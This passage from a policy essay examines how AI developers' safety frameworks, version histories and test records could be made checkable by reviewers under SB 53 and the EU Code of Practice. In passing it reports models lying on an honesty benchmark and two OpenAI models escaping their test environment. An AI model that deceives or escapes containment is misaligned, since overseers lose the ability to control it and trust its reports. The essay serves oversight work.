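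xAI's limit of 50 per cent was almost worthless as a measure of safety. The AI Lab Watch post argues that lying when instructed to has little to do with whether a model pursues goals of its own, and that a model with hidden goals might recognise the test and behave well. The limit is also very lenient, because a model could lie in 49 per cent of the tests and still meet it. Nor would the remaining answers all be honest, since some could be evasive. The post reports that an earlier model, Grok 2, lied 63 per cent of the time and was honest only 14 per cent of the time.

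The number was also less precise than it looked. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for another xAI model, lists a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and 63 per cent without it, so the model passes or fails depending on a setting that xAI's criterion did not mention. The AI Lab Watch post notes a similar gap in the criterion for restricted questions, which did not specify whether testers should use jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

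The June 2026 version contains neither number. If the AI Lab Watch post is right, removing them reduced safety only slightly, but outsiders can no longer compare a published score with a published limit. The final decision now "reflects an overall judgment", a phrase close to OpenAI's wording.

### Systematic assessments of the wording

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI (2025), provides the fullest published scoring. It assesses twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, it gives a score, the supporting quotations and the reasoning, so readers can check any judgment.

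Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall was in practices that at least one competitor had already put in writing.

These scores partly reflect whether the commitments are adequate. One criterion, for example, is whether a company commits to look for unknown risks, so 34 per cent does not mean that a reviewer could test a third of Anthropic's commitments. All four companies discussed above have published new documents since the assessment. The findings about wording are more useful here. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate"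 for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a means of holding them to account.

Scoring written commitments involves subjective judgment, and a commitment may not match what a company does. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers company conduct more broadly. According to the institute, the index uses 33 indicators in six domains. Many of them are unrelated to frameworks, so the results are a poor guide to whether a particular clause is testable.

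Coggins and co-authors argued in 2025 that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any mitigation. They used affordance analysis, which examines what a document requires, encourages, allows or forbids people to do. The same argument largely fits OpenAI's newer document. Under that document, OpenAI must add safeguards only if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, so no test score or outside finding forces it to act.

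OpenAI could still break such a rule. It would clearly do so if its staff recorded that a model's risk was unacceptable and the company released the model unchanged. But a reviewer would need the internal record to find the breach, and a company that expects a review has a reason not to write that finding down.

### Rewriting one clause

OpenAI's clause about estimating risk "where appropriate and practicable" can be made testable without changing OpenAI's aim. The version below uses roles and practices OpenAI already has and adds the missing parts one at a time.

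The actor and the action come first:

> The Head of Preparedness will assign each covered model a risk tier for cyber offence, for chemical and biological weapons, and for loss of control.

A reviewer now knows whose decision to look for and that there should be three tiers for each model. The sentence still lets OpenAI assign them a year after release, so it needs a trigger and a deadline:

> Before OpenAI first makes a covered model available outside the company, the Head of Preparedness will assign it a risk tier for each of these risks.

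Models in internal use would need their own deadline. Two OpenAI models escaped their test environment in July 2026, which is a good reason to write one.

The standard is the hard part, because two honest experts can look at the same results and choose different tiers. OpenAI's cautious practice of assuming that a model has crossed a threshold it cannot rule out offers a way through, if the company turns the practice into a rule:

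> The tier will be the highest one that testing has not ruled out. Testing rules out a tier only if OpenAI ran every evaluation the annex lists for that tier, with the settings listed there, and the model scored below the listed level on each. OpenAI must date the annex before testing begins.

The settings are there because of cases like Grok 4 Fast, where the same model scored both above and below a limit. They also address some of the ways a company can test too gently. In a review of its own compliance in 2024, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best one.

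What remains is the evidence and the exceptions. The exceptions take over the work that "practicable" and "holistic judgment" did before:

> The Head of Preparedness may assign a higher tier for any reason, but may assign a lower tier only if the Safety Advisory Group finds in writing, before release, that a listed evaluation was faulty or could not be run, and OpenAI explains that finding in the model's system card. Before release, the Head of Preparedness will sign and date a record of the scores, the tiers and any such finding.

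Suppose OpenAI lists five evaluations for the middle cyber tier. A new model scores below the listed level on four of them, and the fifth never runs because the test network is down. OpenAI assigns the lowest tier and releases the model. Under the original clause, one reviewer could reasonably find that the fifth test was impracticable, while another could say OpenAI should have waited a week for the network. Under the rewritten clause, both would ask for the Safety Advisory Group's written finding and check its date and the system card. If the finding is missing or dated after the release, OpenAI broke its commitment.

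The new clause has drawbacks. It is many times longer than the original, and OpenAI would have to maintain the annex and keep old copies. The reviewer would also need to see the annex, which OpenAI might not want to publish in full, because a list of tests and pass marks could help someone train a model to pass them. People could still disagree about a few things, such as whether a lightly updated model counts as a new one. xAI's experience with MASK is also relevant here, since OpenAI could fill the annex with easy tests or set the levels far too high, and both reviewers would agree that it had complied.

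### Keeping discretion reviewable

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from principles, such as a duty to drive carefully. Rules are easy to check but work badly in unforeseen situations, and the developers argue that such situations are common in their field.

Their first reason is that the science is immature. Google DeepMind writes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because methods are still developing. Anthropic's early policy made a commitment that was more precise than the science could support. It called for evaluations to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale short of a dangerous capability. In the 2024 review, Anthropic found that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this safety margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence.

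The same review found that Anthropic had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic wrote that the delay had improved the quality of the testing, and it extended the interval to six months. This can fairly be read either as a company learning that a rigid deadline made its safety work worse or as a company relaxing a rule soon after missing it. Outsiders can debate this only because Anthropic had committed to a specific number and then disclosed the miss. If it had promised only "regular" evaluations, it would have had no missed deadline to disclose. Even with a specific number, Anthropic conceded that its definition of the interval had been ambiguous.

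Discretion is also useful because nobody can list every danger in advance. A model might pass every test in an annex and still alarm an experienced tester, and a strict rule would allow its release even if there was good reason to stop it. Rules also become outdated quickly. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It has since stopped listing controls for future models, an approach it found "overly rigid", and instead describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make.

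However, some of the flexibility in current frameworks has no scientific justification. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed deployment only if a model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. In February 2026 the company turned much of this into recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Its main reason was that if careful developers paused and their competitors did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be a good reason to promise less, but better science would not remove it.

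The immaturity of risk science is a persuasive reason for vague wording about thresholds and safeguards, but a much weaker one for the other parts of a commitment. A company does not need a mature science of risk to name the person who signs, set a date or require a written record. SaferAI's scores support this. A company that combined the best practices of the twelve it rated would score 75 per cent for governance but only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk, yet the median score for governance was only 20 per cent.

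A developer can keep its discretion and still let outsiders check its conduct if it states who may depart from a rule, on what grounds, and what record that person must leave. Anthropic does most of this in one clause, which covers cases where it judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high but goes ahead, partly because its own models add little to that risk. In those cases, its risk report must also cover how its models compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of proceeding, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. A reviewer can check for the approvals and the four topics without deciding whether Anthropic was right. However, Anthropic does not specify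 who decides whether the reasoning played a "major role", which makes the approval requirement harder to check.

Google DeepMind could fix its security exception in much the same way. It could name the committee that may accept a lower level of security, turn its examples into a complete list of permitted grounds, and require the committee to record which other companies' models it compared and what it knew about their security. The company would keep the freedom it has now. A reviewer who found no record, or a record citing a ground not on the list, could report a breach.

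A developer's discretion to be stricter than its own rule does not need such conditions. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may pause development whenever it thinks it should, even if its policy does not require it, and no reviewer would want a committee to have to approve the pause first.

Even with this method, a developer could follow the procedure perfectly and approve every departure its staff requested. Publishing the number of departures would help. If a company used an exception for one release in ten, a reviewer could look closely at that release. An exception used for nine in ten would be the company's real policy, and the company should rewrite the rule to match.

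## Establishing which version of a framework applied

Anthropic put five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some developers also have more than one safety document, and a regulator may be able to enforce only one of them. A reviewer therefore has to determine which document, and which version of it, bound the developer on the day of the decision under review.

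According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

### Effective dates, archives and changelogs

A version applies from its effective date, which may differ from its publication date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing each new version on or before its effective date and recording the differences in a changelog. Anthropic also keeps a public list of current and earlier versions. In May 2026 the list included redlines (copies with the changes marked) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It had none for the rewrites of October 2024 and February 2026, which made the largest changes, so readers had to compare those versions with the preceding ones clause by clause.

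Anthropic could stop maintaining this archive without breaking its policy, which only requires the current version to be on its website. However, it has committed to keeping past editions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its public safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the wording of a goal from 19 February 2026, which was for the company to find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October, but anyone can still compare the reported result with the original goal.

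OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no version number or date in its text, so someone who finds a saved copy has to look elsewhere to learn when it applied. SB 53's section on frameworks does not require developers to keep old versions online, although a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. Saving a dated copy of the framework on the day of a release would help researchers who may want to check that release later.

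### When a company disputes that a policy was in force

Even a dated document may leave doubt about whether anyone adopted it. Such doubt arose in the prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility whose gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people. In February 2011, PG&E sent federal investigators a letter about how it chose pipelines for testing. According to SFBay's *PG&E convicted of safety violations in San Bruno explosion*, the letter described a pipeline as unstable, and so in need of testing, only if its pressure had risen more than 10 per cent above the allowed maximum. In April, PG&E withdrew the letter and told investigators that it could find no record that anyone had approved or implemented the 10 per cent policy.

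At the 2016 trial, PG&E's lawyer argued that the company had sent a draft by mistake and had been following a different policy (Insurance Journal, 2016). Prosecutors answered with internal emails and records. According to the Department of Justice, PG&E had operated under the supposed draft from 2009 until 5 April 2011, the day before the date of its withdrawal letter. The jury convicted the company of obstructing the investigation and of five wilful violations of pipeline safety law, and acquitted it of six others.

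The obstruction verdict against PG&E shows that a missing approval record does not necessarily settle which version of a policy applied. Emails, work orders and test results can show which one staff were using. The verdict concerned PG&E's attempt to influence the investigation, so it did not establish a general rule about when a draft becomes binding.

SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks, which makes one kind of dispute over which version applied easier to resolve. If staff followed a weaker internal draft, the developer could not excuse itself by proving that the draft was its real policy. The dispute is harder to resolve when the developer's website shows a stricter framework but the developer insists it had already adopted a weaker one.

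### Changes around the time of a release

Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. That section of the law does not define "material" or specify what a justification must contain. The framework must describe any criteria that trigger updates, but the developer can change the framework at any time.

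Larch, the invented developer whose testers stopped after six of the promised ten days, shows how much this might permit. Suppose it amends its framework on Monday to require only five days of testing, releases the model on Tuesday, and publishes the amendment, with a justification, four weeks later. Larch has met the publication deadline, but whether it complied with its framework depends on which version applied on Tuesday.

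Larch would argue that the 30-day period implies a developer can change its framework before publishing the change. The attorney general would reply that the act requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and that Larch's reading would let a company excuse almost any lapse with an unpublished amendment. The 30 days would still have a use under the attorney general's reading. A developer that moves from ten days of testing to fifteen can start at once and publish later, since fifteen days also satisfies the old rule. The wording supports either reading, but the attorney general's better fits the purpose of a transparency law.

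Even if Larch's reading is right, its transparency report could mislead readers. The report, which Larch publishes with the model, must summarise the steps Larch took to fulfil the framework. If it refers to "our framework" while the website still shows ten days, readers will assume that testing lasted ten days, and the act's ban on misleading statements could apply. Larch would be much safer if it published the amendment before the release, which the act would allow it to do the same morning.

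An amendment adopted on Wednesday could not excuse a breach on Tuesday. But Larch might claim that its executives had agreed to the change on Monday and written it up afterwards. The act does not require a record of when a developer adopted a modification, so to check this claim a reviewer would need a dated approval or messages from Monday.

A developer can also change what a clause requires without editing it. OpenAI did something close to this when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called a clause in its framework ambiguous and used the model's system card to clarify its intent. If a clarification lets a company do less than readers reasonably expected, it has much the same effect as an amendment. A reviewer should check whether the company had written down that interpretation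 before relying on it.

### European and nuclear rules on changes

The EU Code of Practice has stricter documentation rules. For every update, material or not, a signatory must record a version number, the date, and how and why it changed the framework. It must give the European Commission's AI Office unredacted access to the updated framework within five business days of confirming the update. It must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate.

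Under these rules, Larch could not withhold its amendment from the AI Office for four weeks. The public might still have to wait, because the Code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only where necessary. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its European framework, so the Commission may hold a fuller text than the public version. The Code does not forbid a developer from changing its framework just before a release, but the regulator would receive a dated version and a reason for the change.

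American nuclear law goes further by limiting which changes an operator can make alone. Each reactor has a safety analysis report, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews when it licenses the plant. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator may change the plant, or a procedure described in the report, without the commission's approval if the change passes certain tests. The change must not require altering the technical specifications in the licence, cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the report covers, or create the possibility of a new type of accident. The operator also needs approval to depart from the report's method of evaluating safety, so it cannot make a change look harmless by choosing a more favourable calculation.

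When an operator makes a change without the commission's approval, it must write an evaluation explaining why the change did not need approval. It must keep evaluations of procedural changes for five years and send the commission a summary of its changes at least every two years. An inspector can then fault the operator for an inadequate or missing evaluation, even if nothing has gone wrong at the plant.

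A legislature could adapt this for AI by requiring developers to assess whether each change would let them release a model that the old version would have stopped. A developer would have to publish any such change before relying on it, but could make other changes at once and keep a written evaluation. Larch's move from ten days to five would clearly have to be published first. Many cases would be less clear, because AI developers lack the stable baseline that nuclear operators have. The nuclear regulator has reviewed the original safety analysis, whereas no American regulator approves an AI developer's first framework.

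### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI (2026) published its current framework under SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. Neither the document nor its announcement identifies the framework OpenAI had relied on until then.

The applicable framework was almost certainly OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had to have a published framework from 1 January, and there is no sign that it had another one for this purpose. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* reports that OpenAI assessed the model under the Preparedness Framework in February. When a watchdog group alleged that the release broke both that framework and SB 53, OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the text. Nolan's report does not mention OpenAI arguing that the group had the wrong document, which would have been a much simpler defence. This evidence is indirect, so the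 attorney general would want OpenAI to confirm the point.

In February, Nolan described the watchdog's complaint as being about legally binding commitments. Her July article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (2026), described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. Both descriptions can be correct, because OpenAI had designated a new document between the two articles.

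The change affects some of OpenAI's most demanding commitments. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI commits to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The top cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework describes nearly the same capability, but that framework does not require a halt and has OpenAI decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as it would for any other model.

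Before large-scale internal use of a model with "High" cyber capability, the Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The newer document has no equivalent requirement for its middle tier. It mainly covers models OpenAI has deployed externally, and applies to internal use only in some cases. If a model had reached the Critical threshold in March and OpenAI had kept developing it without the safeguards, the attorney general could probably have sued over the halt clause. The same conduct in July would probably not violate the framework that SB 53 enforces.

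The attorney general might argue that the newer document incorporates the older one by reference. OpenAI writes that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on governance. This is a fair argument for treating the appendix as part of the framework, but a much weaker one for the halt clause, because OpenAI designates the newer document for SB 53 and uses the older one for practices that may go beyond the law. OpenAI could still face a claim under SB 53 if it made misleading statements about how it followed the Preparedness Framework.

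In other respects the newer document covers more. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's thresholds are far lower, so a cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would be a catastrophe under the law but fall well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The Frontier Governance Framework uses the law's thresholds and adds tiers for loss of control. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's only framework from January to May, it may not have addressed some of the risks the law covers.

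Replacing one framework with the other was surely a material modification, so OpenAI owed the public a justification. The company said it made the change to show how its practices align with new legal requirements. It did not list the commitments the new document omits or explain why it left them out. For future material updates, OpenAI commits to publishing a changelog with its reasons within 30 days, the same deadline SB 53 sets.

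### How Anthropic revised its policy

Anthropic avoided this uncertainty by designating its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 before the law took effect. The state's 30-day rule does not cover changes to Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, but that policy has a detailed public history going back to 2023 that shows how its commitments have changed.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect the weights of more dangerous models from theft. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people the standard had to stop. The new version, 2.2, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological and chemical danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen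 through a jailbreak than through theft. It also judged that few employees would be able to steal a model.

Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed with ASL-3 protections. A reviewer who used the policy's March version would hold the company to a broader security commitment than the one in force at the release. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the earlier standard, and the company's reasons for the change may be sound. But Anthropic described it as a "minor revision" to a footnote, which doesn't make clear what was removed. Reviewers should use changelogs to locate changes, then compare the texts themselves.

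The February 2026 rewrite went much further, dropping the commitment, described in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Later revisions made smaller changes, some of which tightened the policy and some of which loosened it.

| Version | Weaker, narrower or non-binding | Stronger or clearer |
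|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Many safeguards become industry recommendations; Roadmap goals are not "hard commitments" | Anthropic must publish regular risk reports |
| 3.1, 2 April | | A clearer threshold for automated AI research; Anthropic confirms that it may pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2, 29 April | | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
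| 3.4, 8 July | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; reports may leave out the last 30 days | Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted a public report |

Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules for reporting on individual models between risk reports. Version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research. Under the new version, Anthropic would not treat a model as crossing that threshold if AI greatly sped up research but other factors kept the overall rate of progress from rising. The company argues that progress might then continue at its existing pace. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report, which helps readers match its findings to the right version.

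Anthropic said its main reason for the February rewrite was that careful developers might pause while others raced ahead. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were firmer than this.

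Karnofsky's point answers a charge of noncompliance well, since a company does not break a policy by revising it through the procedure the policy allows, but it does little to answer people who relied on the earlier commitment. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their commitments, and that government should therefore set the standards. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs. Openly withdrawing a commitment also helps reviewers by establishing when it ended, whereas only insiders may know if a company quietly ignores a promise that is still on its website.

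### Commitments that depend on rivals

What some commitments require can change with a competitor's behaviour, even if the text stays the same. The Preparedness Framework's section on marginal risk allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor did and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

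This clause is fairly easy to review because outsiders learn from the public acknowledgement that the requirements have changed. The clause would not excuse OpenAI for lowering a safeguard without acknowledging it. The Frontier Governance Framework does not contain the clause, but OpenAI sets its own acceptable level of risk under that document, so it might take a competitor's conduct into account without announcing it.

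Under Anthropic's current policy, competitors' behaviour determines when the company must be stricter. The commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will reduce overall risk by at least as much as they do, and delay if necessary. Under a third commitment, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could adopt it at similar or lower cost, but it doesn't necessarily have to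 delay.

These commitments do not cover the situation where competition is most dangerous. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and a competitor with weak safeguards is a month behind. Neither commitment to delay applies, because Anthropic does not have a clear lead and its competitors do not all have strong safeguards. Anthropic could still choose to pause, but a reviewer could not say it broke these commitments by going ahead.

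To check that decision, the reviewer would have to establish what Anthropic knew about the competitor that day. Much of the evidence would be inside the competitor, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to be sure which scenario applies. A dated note of what Anthropic believed, and why, would let a reviewer judge the decision without relying on later information.

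## Records that let a reviewer reconstruct a decision

A dated note of what a developer believed is most useful when a reviewer can compare it with other records of the same decision. For one release, the reviewer needs seven:

1. The exact model tested, with an identifier that matches it to the released version. This shows that the test results describe the model the public received.
2. The evaluation settings and raw results, including the prompts, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts and its actual answers. With these, a reviewer can recalculate the score and judge whether staff tested hard enough.
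3. The threshold finding, a dated statement of whether the model had reached a trigger. It establishes which commitments the developer believed applied.
4. The safeguards in place on the day of release. This shows whether the developer put in place what it had promised, and whether testers had tried to break the same safeguards.
5. Dissenting advice, with the names of those who received it. This shows what the approver knew.
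6. The approver's name and dated approval. This shows that someone with the authority to decide did so before the release.
7. Any departure from the framework, with the reason and the person who allowed it. This distinguishes a deliberate exception from an oversight.

A framework may let an executive overrule the safety staff, so dissenting advice doesn't by itself prove a breach. But it can help prove one if the framework requires the approver to consider such advice and nobody passed it on.

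Test settings can change the answer to a compliance question. OpenAI's report on its o3 model listed a score of 59 per cent for both o3 and the older o1 on a virology troubleshooting test in which the model picks one correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that the test's designers later ran both models in a harder format, which requires finding every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. If OpenAI had promised extra safeguards for any model that outperformed its predecessor in virology, the promise would have applied to o3 only in the harder format. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to specify the configuration they tested and report sources of error.

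### A release with one record missing

Suppose the next model from Larch, the invented developer, scores 68 per cent on the virology questions, so Larch must again do ten working days of safeguard testing before release. Test logs show staff at work every weekday from Monday 2 March to Friday 13 March. The safety director signs off that Friday, and Larch releases the model on Monday 16 March. The reviewer has all of this, along with the model's version number, the raw virology results and a memo in which one tester asked for another week.

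During the same two weeks, Larch's engineers replaced the filter that blocks dangerous requests with a faster one, which Larch released with the model. No surviving record shows when the testers' copy of the model received the new filter. If that copy had it from 2 March, staff spent ten days testing the safeguards Larch released, and Larch complied. If engineers installed it on the morning of 11 March, staff spent three days testing those safeguards. If engineers installed it after testing ended, staff spent no time testing them.

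The testers remember that the filter changed but disagree about which week. Running the tests again would show how well the new filter works, but not which filter staff attacked in March. Replaying the logged requests wouldn't help either, because both filters block all of them.

The reviewer has to report that the evidence is inconclusive. In court that would favour Larch, because an attorney general who sues for a penalty has to prove the breach. A company with poor records can therefore do better than one whose good records reveal a lapse. Larch could fix this by adding a sentence to its framework requiring testers to log each day which safeguards they are testing. A missing log would then itself be a breach, much as a missing written evaluation is for a nuclear plant operator.

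### Why the date of a reason matters

If someone writes down a reason before a decision is made, that reason could have influenced the decision, and the writer did not yet know the outcome. Someone who explains the decision afterwards knows what critics have objected to and can choose the most defensible of several reasons. They may do this without being dishonest, since people often remember having been surer than they were.

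xAI's coding model from August 2025 is a good example. The model exceeded xAI's published limit for dishonesty, and the company explained that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. If xAI had exempted coding models before it ran the test, that would have been a rule. If it thought of the exemption after seeing the score, it was an excuse. The published document contains the explanation but doesn't establish when anyone at xAI first adopted it.

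A company that expects a review may write a memo to impress the reviewer, so an early date doesn't prove that the stated reasons are sincere. The reviewer should compare the memo with messages and drafts from the same days. Later explanations are also worth hearing because they may include facts that nobody wrote down, but the reviewer should treat them as testimony from a witness with a stake in the outcome.

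Companies also lose information if they wait until something goes wrong to start keeping records. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU Code of Practice, gives this as a reason to keep records early, warning that by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented".

### OpenAI's commitment to record its justification

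OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and when that justification may no longer hold. This closely follows the Code, which requires signatories to put both in a report to the European Commission's AI Office. The Code also requires them to describe how they made the decision to proceed.

The conditions are the more useful part for a reviewer because later events can show whether they were met. Suppose OpenAI records that a model's cyber risk is acceptable because its filters stop nearly all attempts at misuse, and that the risk would no longer be acceptable if someone published a reliable way around them. If someone does so three months later, the reviewer can ask when OpenAI learned of it and what it did next, without having to judge whether the original decision was wise. A condition such as "if the risk increases materially"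 would be much less useful, since OpenAI could always argue that it had not been met.

The Code requires a signatory to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined, for example because a listed condition has occurred. OpenAI makes a looser commitment to update the report "as appropriate" after a new risk assessment, and only for models subject to the EU AI Act. If a condition occurred, California's attorney general could ask whether OpenAI had written it down beforehand, but would find it harder to identify what the framework required OpenAI to do in response.

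OpenAI writes that recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate", but it does not commit to keeping them with the justification. If the group advised delay and OpenAI released the model anyway, a reviewer would need the original advice, because the justification might describe it only as one of several considerations.

### What developers have to keep

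California's SB 53 has only one retention duty in its section on frameworks, the five-year rule for redacted text. New York's original act, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), went much further, but an amendment in March 2026 replaced its duties with ones modelled on California's.

| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long | Could a third party repeat a test? |
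|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Information it redacted from published documents | Five years | No |
| RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | The full safety protocol with dated revisions; tests and results in enough detail to replicate the procedure | While the model is deployed, plus five years | Yes, with access to the model |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Information it redacted from published documents | Five years | No |
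| EU Code of Practice | Detailed descriptions of the model, the evaluations and their results, and the safety mitigations | At least ten years after the model goes on the market | Perhaps, depending on the detail |

SB 53 requires a developer to keep any paragraph it redacts, but not material it never included. The act requires only summaries of risk assessments and their results, so Larch could publish "the model performed below our threshold", redact nothing, and delete the raw answers a month later without breaking the retention rule. Ordinary American rules on evidence would require Larch to preserve relevant records if it expected a lawsuit, but it might not expect one until after it had routinely deleted them.

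The original New York act required developers to record information on their tests "as and when reasonably possible", which would have discouraged them from assembling the record after a dispute began. It also required enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. The amended duties, in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, include neither requirement. The state's new AI office might still ask for test details under the amendment (New York State Senate, 2026), but the act does not mention a longer retention period.

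The European Commission requires more evidence from signatories to the Code than either American state does from developers. A signatory's report on a model must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, an explanation of how staff elicited its capabilities, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, so a developer that discarded its raw outputs soon after testing would struggle to comply.

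Under the Code, reproducibility is part of a rigorous evaluation. A developer can demonstrate it by securely giving the AI Office enough of its test data, code and computing environment for others to obtain consistent results, or it can rely on other evidence, such as a successful peer review. The ten-year duty covers a "detailed description" of each evaluation, which may not be detailed enough for someone to repeat the evaluation.

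The Code is weaker on records of the decision itself. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management, but the Code sets no retention period for these records and lets signatories wait to compile them until the AI Office asks. A signatory could therefore write a coherent account of a decision years later, from whatever notes remained.

None of these retention rules expressly covers the tested model. Companies update and retire models, and a reviewer cannot repeat a test on a version that no longer exists, even with perfect instructions. Developers could solve this by keeping a secure copy of each tested version, along with its safeguards, for as long as they keep the test records.

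### A standard for reporting evaluations

Where the law requires only a summary, a reporting standard can specify what a useful account of a test contains. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose one in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for tests that use fixed sets of questions or tasks to measure chemical and biological capabilities. They drafted it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how evaluators built and graded the test, how they drew out the model's abilities, the scores, the human or other baseline, and how the developer interpreted the results.

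A developer earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and one point for meeting the fuller requirement. For the model version, the minimum is to report whether the tested version was identical to the released one and which safeguards were active. If staff tested only an earlier version, the developer earns full credit by also estimating how that version's capabilities differed from the released model's. Other criteria cover which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, whether the developer chose those scores before running the test, how long it allowed for interpreting results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant.

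Some of these details could help an attacker. A developer can leave them out without losing credit if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and the report includes a statement from that party. The reader then at least knows that someone outside the company has seen the omitted details.

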